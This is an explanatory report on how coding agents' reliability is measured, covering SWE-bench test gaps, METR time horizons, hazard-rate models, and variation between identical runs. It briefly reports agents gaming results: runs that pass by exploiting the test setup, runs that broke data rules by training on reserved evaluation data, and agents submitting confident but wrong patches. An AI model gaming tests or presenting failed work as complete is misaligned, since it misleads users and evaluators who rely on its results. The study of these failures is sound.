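The effect on each agent's score was small. The leading agent on SWE-bench Verified fell from 55% to 53.6%, because only seven of its passing patches turned out to be wrong. An error of 1.4 points hardly matters when an agent fails 45% of its tasks, but it would more than double a measured failure rate of 1%. The extra tests also have gaps, so they find only some of the wrong patches. The agents date from 2024, so these figures do not show how often current agents produce wrong patches that pass.

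Some runs also pass by exploiting the test setup instead of doing the task, which can distort results badly. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated that the model could complete tasks about 11 hours long half the time if such runs counted as failures, and tasks over 270 hours long if they counted as successes.

### Lucky passes

An agent can also reach a passing solution through a poor process, such as trying similar edits repeatedly until the tests pass. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this a lucky pass and examines 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

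A scoring program labels each step of a run as exploring the code, editing it, checking it or keeping track of the work. It then combines other successful runs of the same task into a map of routes known to work. A run scores well if it covers the important steps on the map in a sensible order. It loses points for undoing its own progress, repeating a failed action without gaining new information, or skipping the final check. A successful run with fewer than 47 points out of 100 counts as lucky.

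By this definition, 10.7% of the successful runs were lucky, with the share ranging from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. Ranking the models by the quality of their runs instead of their pass rates moved some by up to five places.

"Lucky" overstates the evidence. The program scores the steps the agent took, not the finished code, which may be good. An agent that finds an unusual but sensible solution can also score badly because few other runs resemble it. A low score doesn't prove that the agent would fail if it tried again, and repeating the task would test this more directly. The score is more useful as a warning about work where trial and error is expensive or mistakes are hard to undo.

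### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Projects require more from a patch than passing tests. In a separate study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted.

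The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much such decisions vary. They accepted between a third and a half of the agents' patches that had passed the tests. After adjusting for the human result, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or did not fix the reported bug.

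The agents had only one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments from a reviewer and revises the work, so the result does not mean that half of the agents' successes were useless. METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The original fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, so the result may not apply to changes of several hundred lines, which give a reviewer more to object to.

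METR also had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests. The maintainers accepted a patch for only one of 27 tasks, so most of those agents' recorded failures were probably real, despite the flaws that OpenAI found. That is plausible for agents that failed a large share of their tasks.

In ordinary work, reviewers often know that an AI wrote a change, and this seems to make them stricter. *SWE Atlas* and METR judged the code itself, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about changes that had passed their automated checks. It asked how willing they would be to accept such a change without asking for an explanation. For refactoring, 146 reviewers were less willing if an AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. These are stated preferences, not actual decisions, but they suggest that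 many reviewers do not treat passing tests as sufficient evidence that an agent's code is correct.

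## How the failure rate rises with task length

To measure how failures increase with task length, researchers need results from one agent on tasks that range from seconds to many hours. Comparing scores from separate benchmarks of simple and complex tasks does not show this, because the benchmarks differ in much more than length. METR has the best-known data on agents tested across such a range, and uses it to estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time.

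### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task at which an agent has an estimated 50% chance of success, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. The agent usually works several times faster.

METR pays professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals average about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. About four people typically attempted each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). For 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the version from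 January 2026, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, the agent attempts each task in six independent runs, and an automatic grader marks each run as a pass or a failure, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers check for runs that passed by cheating. Counting these runs as successes can greatly inflate the estimate, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

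METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On a logistic curve, each doubling of the task's length lowers the natural logarithm of the odds by the same amount, b:

ln(odds of success) = b × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. A program finds the values of h and b that best fit the agent's results, giving less weight to tasks from large groups of similar tasks.

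The same curve gives the horizons for other success rates. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is about 1.39. If b is 0.6, the odds reach four to one at 2.3 doublings below h, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in the original paper, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

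METR counts a task as long only if its parts depend on each other. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### The latest results and their limits

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a person, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original paper.

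The results apply to work that a program can grade. Models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations that METR's staff did not find useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR also lists reasons why a horizon may not apply to ordinary work. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer or a new employee, so someone who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier tasks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all kinds of valuable work.

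Very long horizons are also hard to measure. Before the November update, METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 took eight hours or more. As a result, the estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

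Some evidence suggests that the gap between test tasks and real work is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons for research work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models on METR's scale. The METR-scale estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated these estimates from scores on other benchmarks, which may explain part of the gap.

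### How well human time measures difficulty

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it, and individual times vary widely. Alexander Barry of METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For tasks with no measured time, 80% of the experts' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

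These errors probably make the strongest agents look better than they are, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose length METR has overestimated. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, though he could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

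In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (November 2026) reanalysed other weaknesses in the human times. Carrying the uncertainty in each task's human time through to the final estimates widened the confidence intervals by 14%. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed. Including these attempts suggests that the tasks are longer than METR assumed, and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Barry's correction lowers them.

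An error shared by all the task times would matter more. If it were as large as the typical difference between people, it would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, an agent with an estimated 50% success rate on 27-hour tasks could then have a true rate from 33% to 67%.

The growth rate is much more reliable than the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, because an error that makes all the tasks look too long raises old and new models' horizons alike. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

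Even exact human times would be an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate each task's difficulty, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Estimated difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Similarly, an agent may be hardly more likely to fail at a 20-minute task than at a 5-minute one, but it is considerably more likely to fail at a 5-hour task.

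### Three curves for the same results

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation using the hazard rate, an idea from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given that it has not failed yet, with minutes measured by the time a human would need for the task.

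If the hazard is constant, success falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

success rate = 0.5^(t / h)

The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and its chance of success halves each time the task grows by that length. An agent with a one-day horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. This would happen if a task consisted of many steps, each with the same risk of failure, and one failed step made the whole task fail. This pattern would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes.

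Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data on language models about as well as the logistic one, with one parameter instead of two. It did not fit the results for people, who succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would have been about 0.4% (Ord's text gives 6.25%, which seems to be a slip).

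Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to the same data in 2026. It adds a shape parameter, k:

success rate = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1. A k below 1 means that the hazard falls during the task, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gives a typical k of about 0.6 for agents and a k of about 0.37 for people, and accepts that his constant-hazard hypothesis was probably wrong.

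For the same 50% horizon, a lower shape parameter means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. Suppose a person with a shape of 0.37 and an agent with a shape of 0.6 have the same horizon. On tasks ten times as long as the horizon, the person succeeds 20% of the time and the agent 6%, while on tasks a tenth as long, the person succeeds 74% of the time and the agent 84%.

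The next table compares the three curves for an agent, using a slope of 0.6 for the logistic curve and a shape of 0.6 for the Weibull.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 88% | 84% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 65% | 63% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 12% | 6% |

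The logistic and Weibull curves are almost identical from half to twice the horizon, where the data are most informative. Hamilton found that the logistic fitted slightly better overall. Barry found that the two curves predicted results about equally well on tasks left out of the fit.

### Whether the hazard really falls during a task

Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot show that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task, although Hamilton's result seems to show this. The short tasks and the long tasks are different tasks, so a falling curve can result from differences between them even if the hazard within each task never changes.

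For example, suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. Across all tasks, 28% of its runs fail within the first hour. Of the runs that last ten hours, 7% fail in the eleventh, because nearly all of them are on the easier kind of task. The hazard appears to fall by three quarters, even though it is constant for each task.

Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proves that it applies to the usual curves. For instance, a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases. Repeated runs add some information, because they show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks.

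Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model when he used the repeated runs in METR's data. In the older version of the data, the five strongest models all showed signs of a rising hazard. In the newer version, those signs depended on which tasks he included, and they disappeared when he used only tasks with measured human times. He also assumed that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

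Controlled experiments can test that assumption by giving an agent longer and shorter versions of the same task. Zhao asked the small open model Qwen3-8B to carry out a chain of simple calculations, each using the previous result. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. In a pilot with 100 chains and eight runs of each version, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed.

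The same steps had therefore become harder. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text). A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had the same problem with 48 and 96 steps, but being asked for more steps also seemed to contribute. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

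Sinha and colleagues (2025) studied long chains of simple steps in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and pointed out that small gains in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks achievable. If steps fail independently and every one must be right, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, ten times as many, though a test of single steps would barely show the improvement.

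Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their input already contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering were much less prone to it.

Both experiments suggest a rising hazard, the opposite of what Hamilton's fit seemed to show. But neither involved programming, and in both a single wrong step spoiled the result. A coding agent can run its tests, notice a mistake and correct it. It is still unknown whether its hazard rises or falls during a real programming task.

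### The 99% horizon

For many purposes, a success rate of 50% or even 80% is too low to be useful. The table shows what the three curves imply for higher rates if the 50% horizon is 27 hours. These values are calculated, not measured. As before, the logistic slope is 0.6 per doubling and the Weibull shape is 0.6.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
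| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 33 seconds | 2 seconds |

The 99% row works as follows, with 27 hours written as 1,620 minutes:

- With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or 0.0145, of the 50% horizon. This gives 23 minutes.
- On the logistic curve, 99% means odds of 99 to 1. The logarithm of 99 is 4.6, and 4.6 / 0.6 is 7.66 doublings, a factor of about 202. This gives 8 minutes.
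- On the Weibull curve, the fraction is 0.0145^(1/0.6), or 0.00086. This gives 1.4 minutes.

The logistic figure in this example is about six times the Weibull figure, while Ord reports a twentyfold gap between the two curves as fitted to METR's data. The gaps differ because the example uses round values for the logistic slope and the Weibull shape, which both affect the gap. With a Weibull shape of 0.6 and the same 50% horizon for both curves, a twentyfold gap requires a logistic slope of about 0.78, which would put the logistic 99% horizon at 28 minutes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in principle, but he concludes that nobody knows which curve is right and that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

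Even if the logistic curve is correct, the 99% horizon is very uncertain. The two horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply a slope of about 0.7, and Barry's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply about 0.41. In the 27-hour example, the first slope gives a 99% horizon of 17 minutes and the second gives about 40 seconds.

The slope for Opus 4.6 is shallow partly because agents sometimes fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no such failures, so a few of them can flatten it. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved on its real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. He also tried a curve that never rises above a 99.5% success rate, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. On that curve, no task is short enough for a success rate of 99.9%.

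METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says an accurate estimate would need many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. The result would also be more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% at a single task length takes about 300 different tasks without a failure, more than Time Horizon 1.1 contains in total. If the grader rejected more than 1% of correct solutions, even a perfect agent would have no 99% horizon.

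METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because in the original paper the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Ord notes that all the horizons grow by the same factor only if the hazard falls by the same factor throughout a task. The evidence that the 99% horizon grows at this pace is indirect. The 80% horizon grew more slowly than the 50% horizon between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it was a quarter as long, and Opus 4.6, where it is about a tenth as long.

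If METR is right, the 99% horizon reaches any given task length a fixed time after the 50% horizon does. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, agents would go from completing 27-hour tasks half the time to completing them 99% of the time in about 22 months under a constant hazard, 28 months on the logistic curve and 37 months on the Weibull.

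## How much identical runs of one task differ, and what that does to trust

An agent that succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks may always solve the same half, or it may solve each task half the time. METR reports a mix of the two. On tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are close to the agent's 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. One success is a good guide to the next run if the task is one the agent always solves, and a poor guide if the agent's results on it are mixed, but a user who has seen only one run can't tell which.

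### Tasks solved every time, sometimes or never

Other experiments with repeated runs also found many mixed results. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam collection. They also analysed public leaderboard runs of newer models on 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models that anyone can download, including Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview, on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how tasks divide over five runs, or six for GPT-5.

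| Model and tasks | Solved every time | Mixed | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR tasks near its horizon | About 33% | About 33% | About 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Terminal-Bench | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench | 33% | 42% | 24% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Agents' Last Exam | 14% | 14% | 72% |

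Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average run (pass@1), 76.2% at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 49.1% in all five (pass^5), so its results were mixed on 27.1% of tasks. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4%, 52.9% and 15.5% on the same measures, with mixed results on 37.4% of tasks. If Devstral-2 had the same 63.5% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about 10% of them in all five runs. Its results therefore depend heavily on the task, but chance still determines the outcome of many runs.

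Sonnet 4.6 had few mixed results only because it never solved most of the tasks. Of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time.

Even an agent that does very well can solve a task once and then fail it on another run. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested models on 17 tasks that involve simulating how structures bend and vibrate. In a simple harness that let it run and revise its code, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of solving a task at least once in three runs (pass@3) and a 77.1% chance of solving it all three times (pass^3). When it couldn't run its code, the figures were 90.6% and 65.9%, so the harness improved both.

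Five runs are too few to identify all the unreliable tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row, so agents would eventually fail some tasks in the "every time" column. Estimates of instability also vary. Sediqin and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6's results changed between a pass, partial credit and a failure on 25% of the 87 tasks. In a second set of runs on 50 of the same tasks, results changed on 46%.

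Newer models aren't always more consistent. From Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the share of tasks whose results changed between identical runs fell from 36% to 27% on Terminal-Bench but rose from 22% to 38% on Agents' Last Exam. With so few tasks, either change could be partly due to chance.

### How far a whole score moves

Averaging over many tasks hides much, but not all, of this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each in two harnesses and at two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Although nothing in the setup changed between the ten repetitions, the gap between a combination's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

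Devstral-2 at temperature 0 had the largest gap, scoring 60.6% on its worst pass through the benchmark and 66.6% on its best. A developer who tested an old and a new version once each could easily mistake a gap like this for progress. Confirming even a 2-point gain typically takes about nine passes per agent, so Bjarnason and colleagues warn that published gains of two or three points may be noise.

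*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, found that many individual results changed between runs while the overall score stayed fairly steady. It tested a model called M2.7 in two configurations that differed only in the feedback given after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should have matched, especially since the temperature was 0, yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one configuration and failed in the other. For a second model, GLM-5, the result changed on 12.7% of tasks, and the score on one project fell from 60% to 25%.

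The rate is similar for Devstral-2. At its recommended temperature, its overall score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between passes, which implies that about 12% of tasks would change result from one pass to the next.

Inconsistent grading could cause some of this variation. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) separates grading differences from differences in the agent's work, using 43 cases from mature company codebases. Qwen3.7-Max ran three times on each case, and the code from its first run was graded three times. Scores for a case varied about 3.7 times as much between runs as between gradings of the same code, so most of the variation came from the agent.

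The three runs had almost the same average score, from 65.4 to 66.7 out of 100. But the agent met 68.4% of the requirements in at least one run and only 33.2% in all three. A user who looked only at the averages would not see that each run met a different set of requirements.

### Fifty-two runs of one task

Most studies of repeated runs try many tasks a few times each, but Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated one task hundreds of times. In each run, the agent has to improve a working program that trains a model to predict which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late. The researchers score the resulting model on a million flights the agent has never seen. The score is the chance that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The original program scores 0.7148.

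One study combined three harnesses with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Every run that followed the rules improved the program, but by amounts ranging from 0.0007 to 0.0547. A grader that checked only whether the program improved would have recorded no failures among these runs, although some of the improvements were almost worthless.

The average scores of the six pairings were within 0.0095 of each other, while the typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107. Choosing between two pairings from a single run of each would therefore be close to guesswork. Even with three runs each, the weaker of two pairings with the same model scored higher in 28% to 44% of possible comparisons. The researchers estimated that detecting the differences they saw between harnesses would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

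A larger model gave a clearer improvement. Averaged over three harnesses, it scored 0.0091 higher than a smaller one from the same family, a difference far too large to be luck over about 150 runs each. But if each model were run only once, the smaller one would still score higher 28% of the time.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven that scored highest. Five of the ten trained on labelled flights that the rules reserved for evaluation. The other five calculated features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. Without these ten runs, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Rule-breaking that is rare overall can therefore be much more common among the best results, so anyone who repeats a task and keeps the highest score has reason to check first how the agent got it.

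These results come from a single machine-learning task, so the numbers may not apply to bug fixes. Still, they show that two successful runs can produce work of very different quality, which pass rates don't measure.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software running it normally picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so in principle the same prompt should always produce the same text.

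In practice, the probabilities change slightly between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With double-precision numbers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference this small matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But a long run contains thousands of choices, and a different token at any of them changes the text that follows.

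In 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab argued that identical runs differ mainly because the load on the servers varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many people had blamed the order in which a chip's parallel processors finish. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change how the chip splits up its sums. The calculation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control how many other requests arrive at the same moment.

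Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the chip use the same order of operations for every batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab used this method to produce identical output in 1,000 repeated runs of the small model Qwen3-8B, but the server processed about 61.5% less text in the same time. Another team later reduced that drop to about 34%.

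Making one user's output repeatable can also slow down other users' requests. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens a second in total, but only about 415 when one of the requests required repeatable output. The paper suggests that this may be why companies mostly keep repeatable output for debugging. A newer system, *CoRun* (2026), avoids the slower calculations by padding every batch to the same size. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the programs that schedule requests and reuse earlier results can also change the output, so controlling the arithmetic isn't enough.

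Even if a model always gave the same output for the same prompt, an agent's runs could still differ. A command that prints the time or a temporary file's name changes the next prompt. The computer the agent works on can also affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different limits on memory and processing power. With strict limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, often when a brief spike in memory use made the system stop the agent's environment. Without limits, 0.5% failed for this reason, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

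Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. With generous limits, an agent could also succeed by installing large software packages that would have exhausted a smaller machine's memory. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic has also noticed that success rates change with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic on its servers, but has not measured the effect.

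### How a small difference becomes a failure

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs to find the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the median position of that token was fifth at the usual temperature and 56th at temperature 0. Both are within about the first 1% of a typical run.

In one example, the task was to let programmers loop over the pages of a Paginator, the part of the Django web framework that splits long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One then continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class, and the other with a plan to check Django's source code. The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

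The example shows how a trivial difference can grow, but most early differences are harmless. Devstral-2's runs also diverged early, yet about 73% of tasks had the same outcome on all five runs. There are usually several ways to word a plan and to write a correct fix. A small difference is most likely to matter when the agent can barely solve the task, or when one of two reasonable first steps leads away from a solution. Bjarnason and colleagues expect runs of longer tasks to vary more because differences have more time to build up, but they did not test this.

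Early divergence also limits how much users could trust an agent with repeatable output. Such an agent would always solve or always fail a task described in exactly the same words, but the result might change if the user changed a word or added a file to the project. Most programmers don't give an agent exactly the same request twice, so they need it to succeed across many slightly different versions of a task.

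Lowering the temperature can also make an agent solve fewer tasks. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and only 20.4% at temperature 0, in the same harness. Its scores varied by about the same amount at both settings.

### Past success as evidence

As the example of agents A and B showed, a user can learn to avoid tasks that an agent always fails, just as programmers work around the known limits of conventional tools. A user learns less from experience with an unstable agent. An agent with an 80% chance of success at a recurring task has a 51% chance of passing three trials in a row. A user who stops checking after three good results would still get a wrong result one time in five.

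One success is some evidence that an agent can do a task, but it leaves a considerable risk of failure on the next attempt. In the Terminal-Bench run that Sediqin and colleagues used as the official result, Opus 5.5 failed 29% of the tasks. On the tasks it passed in that run, it failed about 16% of its other attempts. For Fable 5.1, the corresponding rates were 35% and about 26%.

Failures that occur in only some runs are also harder to investigate than compiler failures, which a programmer can usually reproduce. Suppose an agent fails a task 30% of the time, and its user rewrites the instructions after a failure. The next run has a 70% chance of success even if the new instructions make no difference. The user would need about 60 runs with each version to confirm that the new instructions had reduced the failure rate from 30% to 10%.

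Rabanser and colleagues distinguish assistants, whose work a person reviews before it takes effect, from systems that act alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a system that acts alone.

### Reliability measured separately from accuracy

The final version of the study by Rabanser and colleagues compares the reliability of 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with their accuracy, or average success rate. The researchers tested the models on 165 general research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA collection and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 airline tasks because of known errors. The study doesn't include programming benchmarks, so its results are only indirect evidence about coding agents.

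They assessed four aspects of reliability with 12 measures:

- For consistency, they ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, the actions taken and the resources used.
- For robustness, they reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time and changed the format of the data.
- For predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was and compared its answer with the result.
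- For safety, a language model judged how often the agent broke rules, such as those against unauthorised changes to a booking, and how serious each violation was.

The outcome consistency of a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeeded. A task run five times scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. This formula replaces a stricter one in Princeton's earlier methodology. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

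The next table gives four examples from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The confidence column shows how often an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Confidence | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable overall | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
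| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Least consistent | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

With five runs per task, a consistency of 0.85 means that two runs of the same task end differently about 9% of the time, and a consistency of 0.55 means about 28%.

The confidence scores may be the most worrying result for users, because the most accurate agent was hardly more confident when it succeeded than when it failed. If its confidence were clearly lower on wrong results, a person could check only the doubtful ones. Newer models are better than older ones at estimating their average success rate, but on GAIA they aren't noticeably better at telling which results are wrong.

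Agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but had more trouble when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. The worst-affected agent kept 76% of its original accuracy after the rewording.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy have produced only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. However, the gains in the overall reliability score look small partly because scores start high. Even the least accurate agent scores 0.69 overall, and every agent scores at least 0.84 on robustness. Reliability and accuracy are less separate than the paper suggests, since the six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate. The separate measures are more informative than the total, especially those showing that agents' confidence is only weakly linked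 to their success.

### Consistently wrong

Consistency is useful only together with a success rate. The least accurate agent on the tracker has a consistency of 0.80, nearly as high as that of the best agents, because it consistently fails. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), a study of agents that improve qualities of software other than its functions, the older model GPT-4.1 scored 0.0 in all five rounds.

A consistent failure is harmless if the user can see it, but it can also be silent. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It calls a task a "silent semantic failure" if the agent submits a patch every time and none of the patches passes the tests.

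| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Silent semantic failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 tasks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 tasks |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 tasks |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 tasks |

Gemini solved more tasks than GPT-5, and many of its failures were visible because it submitted nothing. A company that monitored only whether its agents finished their work would still rank GPT-5 first and Gemini last. Rerunning GPT-5 would not have exposed its 19 silent failures either, because every run looked complete.

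Mehta found that the wrong patches for a task resembled each other, and concludes that the agent repeats the same misreading of the problem. The evidence is suggestive but limited. He compared the wrong patches with patches for unrelated tasks, which would differ anyway because they change different code. GPT-5's wrong patches for the same task had an average text similarity of only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they were far from identical.

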